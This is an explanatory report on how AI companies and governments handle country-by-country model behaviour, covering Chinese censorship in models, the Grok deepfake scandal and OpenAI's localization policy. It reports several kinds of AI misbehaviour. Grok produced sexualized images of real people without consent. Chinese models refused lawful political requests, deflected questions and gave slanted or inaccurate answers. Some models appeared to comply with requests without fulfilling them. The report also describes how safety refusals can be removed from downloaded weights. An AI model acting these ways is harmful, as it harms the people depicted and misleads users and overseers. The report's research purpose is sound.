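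*SafeWorld* trained a single model on the rules of 50 countries. Maintaining one model takes far less work than maintaining a separate one for each country, but every copy contains every country's rules and must still apply the right ones for the user.

A newer test suggests that knowing a rule is easier than noticing when it applies. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 sensitive points in each of ten countries, collected with the help of native speakers. Five of the 20 were legal traps, on subjects such as blasphemy, insulting a monarch or photography. The researchers first asked ten leading models about each point fairly directly, then hid it as a minor detail in a larger task, such as planning an event. The models recognized 83.2% of the problems in the direct questions and 49.9% in the larger tasks.

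The models did best on American scenarios, at 69.5%, and worst on Indian ones, at 37.7%. Each country's scenarios were in one of its languages, so the gap could reflect the models' command of Hindi as well as their knowledge of India. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 76.1%, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 11.5%. All ten models did worse on hidden questions than on direct ones. Stronger models have come out since the test, so the best model available now would probably score higher.

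Using a separate model for each country would not necessarily solve this. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries or languages, and most recognized fewer than 15% of the hidden problems. Many were small, so a richer developer might do better. But a company that replaced its main model with a weaker local one would also give users in that country worse answers on other subjects.

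The test measured whether models warn users about a local problem, not whether they obey a government's restriction. A model could explain to the user that a country punishes insults to its king and still write the insult.

### Checking what a company has done

Regulators and researchers can check a block by trying to use the service from the blocked country. For the other methods, they have to send the same prompts from several countries, repeat each one because a model's answers can vary, and compare the results. They have to repeat these tests after every update.

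Counting refusals is no longer enough to show which subjects a model restricts. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that newer models such as GPT-5 sometimes appear to comply with a request without fulfilling it. If a chatbot responded to Request B with two polite paragraphs about families in general, an automated test might record this as an answer, and the user might not realize that the company had restricted the subject.

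A written policy for a filter is easier to inspect than a change in a model's parameters, and harder to remove by accident. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing models while they run and found that 15 already have commercial building blocks. He notes that fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, whereas controls on the company's platform can remain in place. But platform controls apply only while the company runs the model, so neither kind is secure once someone has downloaded it.

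### Why the location of the servers doesn't matter

AI companies often let business customers choose the region where their data is stored and processed. A German hospital, for example, may insist on servers in Germany. The location can affect who can access the data and which rules on international transfers apply, but it doesn't make the model follow German rules on what to say.

A trained model is a very large set of numbers that stay the same when it is copied from Texas to Frankfurt, so with the same settings and instructions it will produce the same range of answers. Wang and Suresh found the same link between the language of a prompt and the country whose rules the model used in the three models they ran on their own equipment as in the four they reached through the developers' services. Qwen3-8B, one of the three, used China's rules in 37.8% of its answers to Chinese prompts and in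 none of its answers to English ones. This pattern fits the explanation, but they didn't test it directly by running the same model in two places.

A company could attach a stricter filter to its Frankfurt servers, but the filter would change the model's behavior for everyone whose requests went through Frankfurt, including users in Denmark and Austria. To apply a German rule only to users in Germany, the company would still have to find out who is there.

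### Travelers, business customers and agents

A French tourist in Los Angeles has a Californian network address and a French bank card. The network address is the better signal of whether California's suicide protocol applies, and the card's billing country is the better signal of whether French consumer rights apply when the tourist cancels a subscription. A company that stores only one country for each user will get one of these two decisions wrong.

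Phones also make it harder to tell which country a user is in. When someone uses a mobile connection abroad, the foreign network often sends the traffic back through their home operator, so the phone appears to be in its home country. A company may also have to decide whether to check a user's location once at sign-up, at the start of each conversation or with every message. Frequent checks give a more current location for travelers, but they can cause a chatbot's rules to change in the middle of a conversation, for example when the user's train crosses a border.

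Business customers are harder to handle because the company that runs the model may have no direct contact with the person using it. For example, the Dublin company whose model runs the Maltese companion app receives requests from the app's server, perhaps in Frankfurt, and payments from Malta. Those requests may not reveal that the user is a teenager in Seville. Ansari treats the model's developer, the business that deploys it and the end user as separate parties because each controls different things and can undermine different safeguards.

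The Dublin company could require the app to send the user's country with each request, or make the Maltese company contractually responsible for applying local rules. The first option lets the Dublin company adjust the model's behavior, but it has to trust the country the app reports. The second puts the duty on the business that deals directly with the user, though a small app developer may know very little about the law in 27 countries. If the Maltese company sells to other businesses, there is another company between it and the user.

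A single request to an AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools and websites, can involve several countries. An agent might run on a server in Finland for a user in Spain, order medicine from a pharmacy in Germany and write to a doctor in Canada. The visit to the German pharmacy's website appears to come from Finland. Spanish law may restrict what the user can import, and the Canadian doctor may be entitled to know that software wrote the message.

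For a task like this, the company would have to check the relevant country each time the agent is about to pay for something or contact someone, because a single check at the start would miss most of the rules. The agent would also have to recognize when a local rule applies. *XL-SafetyBench* tested only single text answers, so it gives no figures for agents. But an agent usually encounters local law as a small detail in a larger job, and the tested models overlooked half of the problems presented that way.

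## What happens when a model is trained in one country and run in another?

The country where a company trains a model can affect the model's answers, but moving the trained model from Texas to Frankfurt doesn't change them. If the developer trains a model to satisfy one government, that government's restrictions can stay in the model wherever people later run it.

Companies can train, publish and run a model in different countries. Training takes data, engineers and a large computing center, and it produces a file of numbers called weights. The developer can publish this file from a second country, and a business in a third can download it, adjust it and offer the model to the public as a hosted service.

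Stability AI, which AIPPI's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes as UK-based, trained its image generator Stable Diffusion in the United States and let people in Britain download the weights. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Cursor, an American company, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi 2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. A programmer in Madrid who uses Composer 2 deals with Cursor and may never have heard of Moonshot.

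Training a model in one country and running it in another can help a company avoid a country's law on training. It can also expose users to restrictions from a country that has no authority over them.

### Training where copying is lawful

Copyright is the clearest example of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity across borders to avoid a rule. Training a model involves copying huge numbers of texts and pictures. Some countries allow this without the owners' permission and others restrict it, but each country's law normally covers only copying on its own territory. Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, concludes that a developer can therefore do the copying in a permissive country and sell the model in countries where the same training would have been illegal.

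Google used a similar approach for its book search service. According to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold in *AI regulation*, Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright. Europeans could use the service, but EU copyright law did not apply to the scanning.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in a British court for training on its pictures, but dropped that claim because the training had taken place in the United States, according to Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty’s UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap between copyright*. Getty then argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into Britain by offering the model's weights for download there. Getty's reasoning was that making the weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright, according to Adde (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability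 AI*.

The High Court rejected this in November 2025. It accepted that something intangible can be an imported "article", but held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they had never contained or stored Getty's pictures. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train abroad without being subject to British copyright law.

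A judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" because the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025), and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Popple and Acton (2026) point out that the appeal won't decide whether Stable Diffusion stores copies of the pictures, because Getty never alleged that it does. If Getty wins, a developer could be liable in Britain for how it made a downloadable model abroad. The developer of a chatbot that stays on a foreign server would presumably still not be liable, since its British users import nothing.

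### How governments can respond

The EU AI Act requires model providers to have a copyright policy, and according to one of the Act's recitals, that policy must follow EU law wherever the training took place. Rättzén thinks this closes the loophole of training abroad but could subject a single training run to several conflicting copyright laws if Brazil and other countries do the same. A developer can't train the same model separately for each law. The approach also lets one country penalize copying that another country's legislature deliberately allowed.

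International treaties settle how far a country may apply its patents to imported products made abroad using a patented process. Rättzén suggests a similar agreement for AI models and the copying involved in training them.

Governments can also regulate what a model produces, regardless of where the developer trained it. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A developer can't avoid that kind of liability by training elsewhere, but such liability doesn't help a photographer whose pictures improved a model that never reproduces them.

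It is unclear how often companies move their training for legal reasons. Rättzén knew of no developer that had done so by 2024. Lancieri and colleagues think digital companies can relocate production cheaply but seldom do, partly because they know governments can extend their laws in response. Stability's case is also inconclusive, because a company might train in the United States for the computing centers or engineers there.

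Most model behavior norms are harder to avoid by training a model abroad, because they concern the answer a user receives. Training a chatbot in Japan would not exempt it from a Spanish rule on sexual role-play with minors.

### What China requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu describe the main provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms "the nation's image". Companies must screen for illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can fine companies or shut them down.

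*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, explains how technical standards turn these broad terms into a test. A provider that wants approval must submit a set of 2,000 questions and keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. Its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of the questions, either by refusing or by staying within official limits, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Providers probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a provider could choose questions about cooking and geography and pass with a model that refuses many legitimate questions about elections.

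The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and register, and 611 services had registered by November 2025. Pan and Xu say that every Chinese model needs government approval before release, but the wording of Article 17 is narrower.

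Formally, then, China has a country-of-destination rule, so the measures don't require Moonshot to make Kimi refuse a question from a user in Madrid. But Moonshot needs a model it can offer in China, and training the restrictions into one model for everybody is cheaper than maintaining a second, unrestricted model for export. If it publishes the weights of that model, Chinese rules can influence answers in Spain much as a country-of-origin rule would, although Spain never agreed to them.

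### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. About 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

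The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability can't fully explain it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the measures, refused least. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but one early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish the cause.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more precise experiment on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition, and changed only the place names and the name of the government. The models refused these shares of the English requests:

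| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Each model received the same requests in all three settings, so general caution can't explain why its refusals varied by setting. Kimi, for example, wrote an organizing plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the city was Chinese. The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to organize people in support of a government, which suggests that they are sensitive to mobilization as well as criticism.

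The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, so this pattern is not unique to Chinese developers. Liu and colleagues also measured how much more often Chinese models refused requests than American ones did. This gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests, but with only eight models, a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

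### Slanted answers and the language of the question

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers deflected, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from about 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore underestimate how often the models withheld help in Chinese.

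Restrictions meant for questions about China can also affect questions about other countries. CEIAS put 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan, to four Chinese models. When the researcher asked Kimi how Australia views the international order, it began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten topics with the most problems, these shares of the answers replaced much or all of the requested information with material about China:

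| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

Questions about food, geography and most economic subjects caused no such problem, except when they concerned Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is part of China.

These figures are less reliable than those from the petition experiment. CEIAS asked each question once, used Claude to score the answers, and tested no models from outside China for comparison. But the models differ greatly, which shows that Chinese regulation does not produce the same result at every company.

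Europeans who use Chinese models may see fewer Chinese Communist Party talking points if they ask in their own languages. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured the share of those talking points that a model's answers agreed with. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American reference models did.

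Even the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. State-coordinated media can enter the training data of models the state doesn't regulate, and Waight (2026) demonstrates that it can influence their answers. A government can therefore affect a foreign model without a legal rule or a domestic developer, by filling much of the material available in a language with its own views.

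### In the weights or in the app?

A refusal in DeepSeek's app may come from the model or from a filter the company runs around it. The difference matters outside China because the filter affects only people who use DeepSeek's servers, while anyone who downloads the weights also gets the restrictions in them.

The app has a filter that monitors questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a response on a sensitive subject, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains. Researchers can bypass this filter by running the model on their own computers. *R1dacted* (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and still found censorship, which must therefore come from the weights.

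The same study got a very different result from QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model censored very little when the researchers ran it locally, but its official web version censored much more. Alibaba evidently applied most of the restrictions in the hosted service, so a foreign company that downloaded the model would have avoided them.

Most recent measurements don't separate the effects of the model from those of the hosting service. Liu and colleagues counted a block by the hosting platform as a refusal. CEIAS reached its models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts that may add their own instructions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also used OpenRouter, and its tests of Qwen3 Max returned error codes for sensitive prompts, which suggests that a server rejected them before they reached the model. The high refusal rates describe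 what users of these services encounter, but they don't show how the same model would behave on a European company's own machines.

### Can others remove the restrictions?

A company that downloads a model can change it by training it further. Independent groups have done this to DeepSeek-R1, and other groups have identified and removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that the altered versions answer political questions without refusing and largely keep their scores on other tests. It describes R1's censorship as a substantial part of what the model learned, but one that can be partly edited.

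But a model that never refuses can still give a slanted answer. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of steering public opinion by shaping content. Both findings can be true if further training removes refusals more easily than it changes how a model describes Xinjiang. Refusals are also much easier to count, so a developer may believe it has solved the whole problem when it has only removed the refusals.

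Results conflict on whether censorship carries over through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Albergotti reports that the DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's model answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, however, states that DeepSeek-R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it.

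The training examples may explain the difference. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so the DeepSeek answers used to train it may have included few about politics. CTGT tested only one pair of models, used other AI models as judges, and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. Its result shows that a distilled model can lack the original's restrictions, but a company would still have to test its own model.

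Political tests may not be enough either. CEIAS describes research by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a politically sensitive context, such as use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. A business that bought a coding tool built on such a model would have little reason to look for this problem. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that developers can pass on hidden restrictions without their users' knowledge.

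### Who answers for a downloaded model?

When Lithuania suspended RTR Planeta, it knew which company chose the programs and which cable companies had to stop carrying them. No single company controls the output of a downloadable model the way the broadcaster controlled its programs.

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model that refuses to write sexual role-play. A hobbyist in Poland retrains it to stop refusing and publishes the new version, which a company in Malta uses for a companion app. A teenager in Seville sends the app Request A.

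The developer made the model, but included a safeguard that someone else removed. Spain could argue that the developer should have expected this, since removing refusals is common and fairly easy. But the developer may have no office or assets in Europe, and even a cooperative developer can't change copies that other people already have. It can publish a safer version, but the hobbyist doesn't have to use it.

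The hobbyist is more directly to blame, but may be anonymous and unable to pay a fine. Responsibility becomes harder to trace as more people modify a model. Albergotti asks what nationality an American model has if its developer distilled it from a Chinese model that was itself distilled from an American one.

The Maltese company is the best target. It is identifiable, chooses which model to use, and can add an age check or a filter, or switch to another model. It is also established in the EU, so Spain can use the e-Commerce Directive's derogation if Malta does too little. A regulator can order the company to fix its app without first settling whether the fault lies in the original weights or in the hobbyist's changes. If the company were outside Europe, Spain could still try to block the app.

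None of this works if the teenager downloads the model and runs it on a laptop, because then no company is supplying the answers. Spain could make the user liable under criminal law for some material, such as child abuse images, but it would be odd to punish a minor to enforce a rule meant to protect minors. Parents could supervise the laptop, but a model running offline leaves no record with a provider for them to check.

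Spain could instead take action against the website that offers the download. Getty's argument similarly treats making weights available in Britain as importing an article. British courts could hear that case because Stability AI is a British company and responded to the lawsuit. A download site in another country might remove a file on request, but it could not delete the copies people had already made.

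It is also hard to tell from download counts who is using a model. CAISI reported that in its first month, people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a tenth as often as DeepSeek-R1. But one download could run on a single laptop or serve an app with a million users, and people can pass copies on without returning to the site. A cable company, by contrast, can tell a regulator which channels it carries and how many homes receive them.

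A regulator can still reach most users by acting against hosted apps, because the strongest models need expensive hardware that few people own. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers will stay largely outside its control. This weakens both child protection and censorship. An adult in a country that restricts Request B, the question about same-sex relationships, can ask a downloaded model without needing permission from a provider or the government.

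## Do companies and governments accept country-by-country behavior?

A government can do little about a model on a private laptop, but most people reach chatbots through a company's servers, where the company can allow an answer in one country and refuse it in another. In early 2026, Elon Musk's American AI company xAI restricted its chatbot Grok by country during a scandal, and OpenAI, also American, published a policy for local versions of ChatGPT. Several governments accepted limits that applied only within their own borders, though they doubted whether the limits worked.

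### Grok and the first blocks

xAI gave Grok an image generator in the summer of 2025, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to put people from photographs into bikinis or lingerie, and Grok posted the results on X. During one 24-hour period it produced as many as 6,700 sexualized images an hour, according to an analysis cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The European non-profit behind AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them, and people who looked 18 or younger in 2%. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, so the second figure is approximate.

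X first tried limiting the feature to paying subscribers. Grok told users of the change on January 9, 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. An Indonesian official said Grok had no effective safeguards against making pornography from photos of Indonesian residents, and Malaysia's regulator complained of "repeated misuse", according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Malaysia had already warned the company, whose safeguards relied largely on users reporting images after someone had made them.

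In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered blocks on some of Grok's answers because they insulted President Erdoğan and others. Indonesia and Malaysia later blocked the whole chatbot, including its harmless uses. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the Indonesian block as the first direct state intervention against Grok, although the Turkish order came earlier.

### What X changed, and where

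On January 14, Musk wrote that Grok's principle was to "obey the laws of any given country or state", as Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) reports. Taken literally, this is a country-of-destination rule with no minimum standard, because what Grok may do with someone's photo would depend entirely on local law.

X's measures, announced the same day, were stricter than that in one respect. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, and it did not limit this to particular countries. But according to the German broadcaster DW, X said it would geoblock newly generated images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

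| Change in January 2026 | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Grok's X account stopped editing photos of real people into revealing clothing | Worldwide |
| Only paying subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account | Worldwide |
| Grok stopped generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | Only where such images are illegal |
| Governments blocked access to Grok | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines |

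The table records what X announced, but users sometimes found something different. X also did not list the countries where it considered the generated images illegal, so a woman in Lisbon could not look up whether the geoblock protected her, and a regulator could find out only by asking X or trying the tool.

X did not explain why one restriction was worldwide and the other was not. Pressure at home may be part of the reason. California's attorney general began investigating on the day of the announcement and ordered the company to stop two days later. Thirty-five state attorneys general also wrote to xAI. A company has little to gain from keeping a behavior available in the remaining countries when its home state and governments abroad both object to it.

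The order of events doesn't show which government influenced X most. X acted four days after Indonesia's block, two days after the British media regulator Ofcom opened a case, and the same day California acted.

### Did the geoblock work?

The Associated Press tried Grok the morning after the announcement. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's separate website and app. A free account in California could still generate images of people in bikinis. Taylor Wessing cites reports that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate such images of real people.

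This is partly because users could reach Grok in several ways. X had promised to stop the Grok account from editing photos, and its geoblock covered that account and the version of Grok built into X. The statement DW quotes did not mention Grok's separate website and app.

Reuters ran a larger test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. On January 27 and 28, it complied with 29 of 43 requests.

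The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the drop could be due to chance, and Reuters could not tell whether X had changed anything. Grok's competitors ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests without relying on the user's location, so refusal was technically possible.

The Independent gives combined figures for the two countries, so they don't show whether Grok was any stricter in Britain. At least one London reporter got images of a colleague in a bikini after telling Grok that he had been abused as a child. Grok's X account did post fewer such pictures publicly. But after the announcement, AI Forensics found that users could still make sexualized images, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Months later, WIRED found dozens of sexualized deepfakes on public Grok.com links,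 as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports.

British law made the promise hard to interpret. In mid-January, sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime in Britain, but creating one did not become a crime until February 6. A geoblock limited to places where the images are "illegal" therefore did not clearly have to stop people in Britain from making them in January. Ofcom said only that undressed images "may" amount to intimate image abuse. A company that ties its model to local law has to follow every change in that law and decide borderline cases itself, and X had an interest in reading the law narrowly.

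Some governments were quickly satisfied. Malaysia restored access to Grok on January 23 after X introduced its safeguards, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The Philippines also lifted its block, and Indonesia did so conditionally at the start of February.

### The British and European investigations

Ofcom accepted geofencing in principle from the start. When it opened its case against X on January 12, Ofcom (2026) explained that the UK's Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see, and that X could protect people in Britain without affecting users elsewhere. The case was about whether X had done enough to protect people in Britain. If Ofcom finds that it had not, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

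In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images, because the Act covers only content that users share with each other, search results and pornography. The Act doesn't apply when a chatbot, without searching the web, makes a non-pornographic image that only one user can see. Ofcom could therefore investigate how an image spread on X but not how Grok created it. The British data protection authority, whose powers do not depend on sharing, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on the day of Ofcom's statement.

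Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok rather than rely on the company's word, with its researchers to run tests from their own accounts and devices in February and March (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on October 14, Ofcom reports that it discovered unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then dropped the child-protection part of the case for now, without a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional decision.

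On January 26, the EU opened its case to examine whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to X's network (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) summarized her study of the three annual risk reports X had published. None of the reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

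Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or one of X's "related systems", a phrase that also matters for ChatGPT's designation as a search engine. She wants the Commission to rule that a platform cannot leave a built-in chatbot out of its reports. Her argument concerns what X should have done before launch, so a geoblock introduced after the scandal does not address it.

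X's separate 120-million-euro fine under the same Act, in December 2025, concerned its verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies on July 15, 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

### OpenAI's limits on local versions

Three weeks after X's announcement, OpenAI published its localization policy. Unlike Musk's principle, it sets limits that local law is not supposed to override. Under the policy, no version of a model, including one built with a government, may enable persecution or mass surveillance, manipulate people on a large scale, or erode participation in civic life. OpenAI also promises to protect privacy in every version.

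The remaining promises cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. They include promises that localization will not change the substance or balance of facts and that ChatGPT will disclose legally required omissions. Each affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT will also identify anything OpenAI has added, such as a territorial claim that a government might require in every answer about a disputed border.

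The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, explains how a fixed balance of facts can coexist with legal bans. The December 2025 edition bars localization from overriding any principle above the "guideline" level, the lowest in the document, except for legal compliance. The February policy repeats the rule without the exception. Yet the promise to disclose omissions makes sense only if something can be removed from an answer to comply with the law.

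Together, the two documents allow ChatGPT to leave out what a country's law prohibits, as long as it tells the user. They do not appear to allow it to add false claims in its place. If a user in a country that restricts the subject makes Request B, the question about same-sex relationships, ChatGPT could explain that local law prevents a full answer, but it should not call homosexuality a disease.

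The notice does not fully preserve the balance, though. If the law bans only favorable descriptions of same-sex relationships, and ChatGPT omits those but keeps everything critical, the answer is slanted even with the notice. The user would at least know to look elsewhere, unlike users who get deflecting answers from some Chinese models.

OpenAI's policy also doesn't explain what happens if a government prohibits the notice. Online platforms already face this problem. In February 2024, X withheld some accounts and posts in India under government orders. X said that it disagreed with the orders and that the law prevented it from publishing them. If a government banned the notice, OpenAI would have to break its promise to users, break the law or stop answering on the subject.

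### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's one announced pilot is uncontroversial. In Estonia, it has adapted ChatGPT for students to the local curriculum and teaching methods. Matching ChatGPT to what Estonian 16-year-olds study in history does not require withholding anything from them, so the pilot does not test the difficult part of the policy.

The version for the United Arab Emirates might. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported the project on the day OpenAI published its policy. G42 is an AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and national security adviser. The parts of the story do not all rest on the same evidence:

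| Claim about the Emirati version | Source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is fine-tuning it for use by the country's government | OpenAI officials |
| It will reflect the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the project |
| The UAE hopes it will follow the monarchy's political line | One unnamed person who worked on the project |

The two claims from unnamed sources conflict most with OpenAI's public promises. They describe plans and hopes from February, when the parties had not settled the details, and are not evidence of how a finished model behaves. The only source for the claim about the monarchy's political line was describing what the customer wanted, and OpenAI may have refused.

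Even if the story is right, it is unclear which promises the Emirati version would break. OpenAI's commitments on the balance of facts and on notices apply to products it offers directly to consumers, and a chatbot for government employees may not be one. OpenAI also bans manipulation in every version, but it would have to decide whether a consistently pro-government tone counts as manipulation. An official who uses such a chatbot to draft a public statement could also pass its slant on to people who never used it.

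According to Albergotti, ordinary users in the UAE will keep the global version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI plans to adapt it only where Emirati law prohibits content, showing users a notice when it does. In his example, which is close to Request B, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request violates the law. Unlike a notice that information is missing, this message tells the user that asking was illegal, which may be wrong and could frighten people away from lawful questions.

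OpenAI also has a financial reason to accommodate the UAE. An investment company backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti expected the UAE to be important again as OpenAI sought another $50 billion. OpenAI's public rules matter most in countries where enforcing them could harm its interests, though the investment does not show that OpenAI changed the model in return.

### What other developers promise

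Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, contains a related protection. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict the subjects it discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. OpenAI's notices are supposed to give the reason as well, but that promise covers OpenAI's own consumer products, while Anthropic's protection also covers products that other businesses build with Claude.

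Musk's statement about Grok is the closest thing xAI has to a localization policy, but it doesn't include a promise to tell users when a legal restriction blocks their request. The Reuters test shows why such a notice would help. When Grok did not produce an image, the reporters often could not tell why. Sometimes it gave an error message or showed a different person, and it called a request inappropriate in only seven cases. A user who gets an error message can't tell whether the cause is a legal restriction or a technical fault.

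Social networks have long handled this part of the problem by withholding content country by country. In 2012 Twitter, now X, introduced a tool that hides a post in one country and shows users there that the company has withheld it. X still uses this method, and in May 2026 it agreed with the British regulator to withhold in the UK accounts run by or for banned terrorist organizations (Ofcom, 2026). The tool is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no existing post to hide.

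### Do national orders stop at the border?

Courts argued for two decades about whether one country's order should apply to the whole internet before anyone asked the same question about chatbots.

In 2000 two French organizations sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Displaying such objects for sale was illegal in France but lawful in the United States. Yahoo said it could not reliably identify French visitors. The Paris court consulted three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French visitors by their network addresses, and about 90% if it also asked the remaining users where they were. The court then ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France.

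The order did not require Yahoo to change anything for Americans, but in January 2001 Yahoo banned such items from its auctions everywhere, while denying that the French case was the reason. An American judge later declared the order unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with freedom of speech. An appeal court dismissed that case in 2006 without deciding whether the order was enforceable. Location databases now identify a user's country far more accurately than the experts thought possible, so companies can no longer argue convincingly that local restrictions are impossible, though applying one rule to everybody may still be cheaper.

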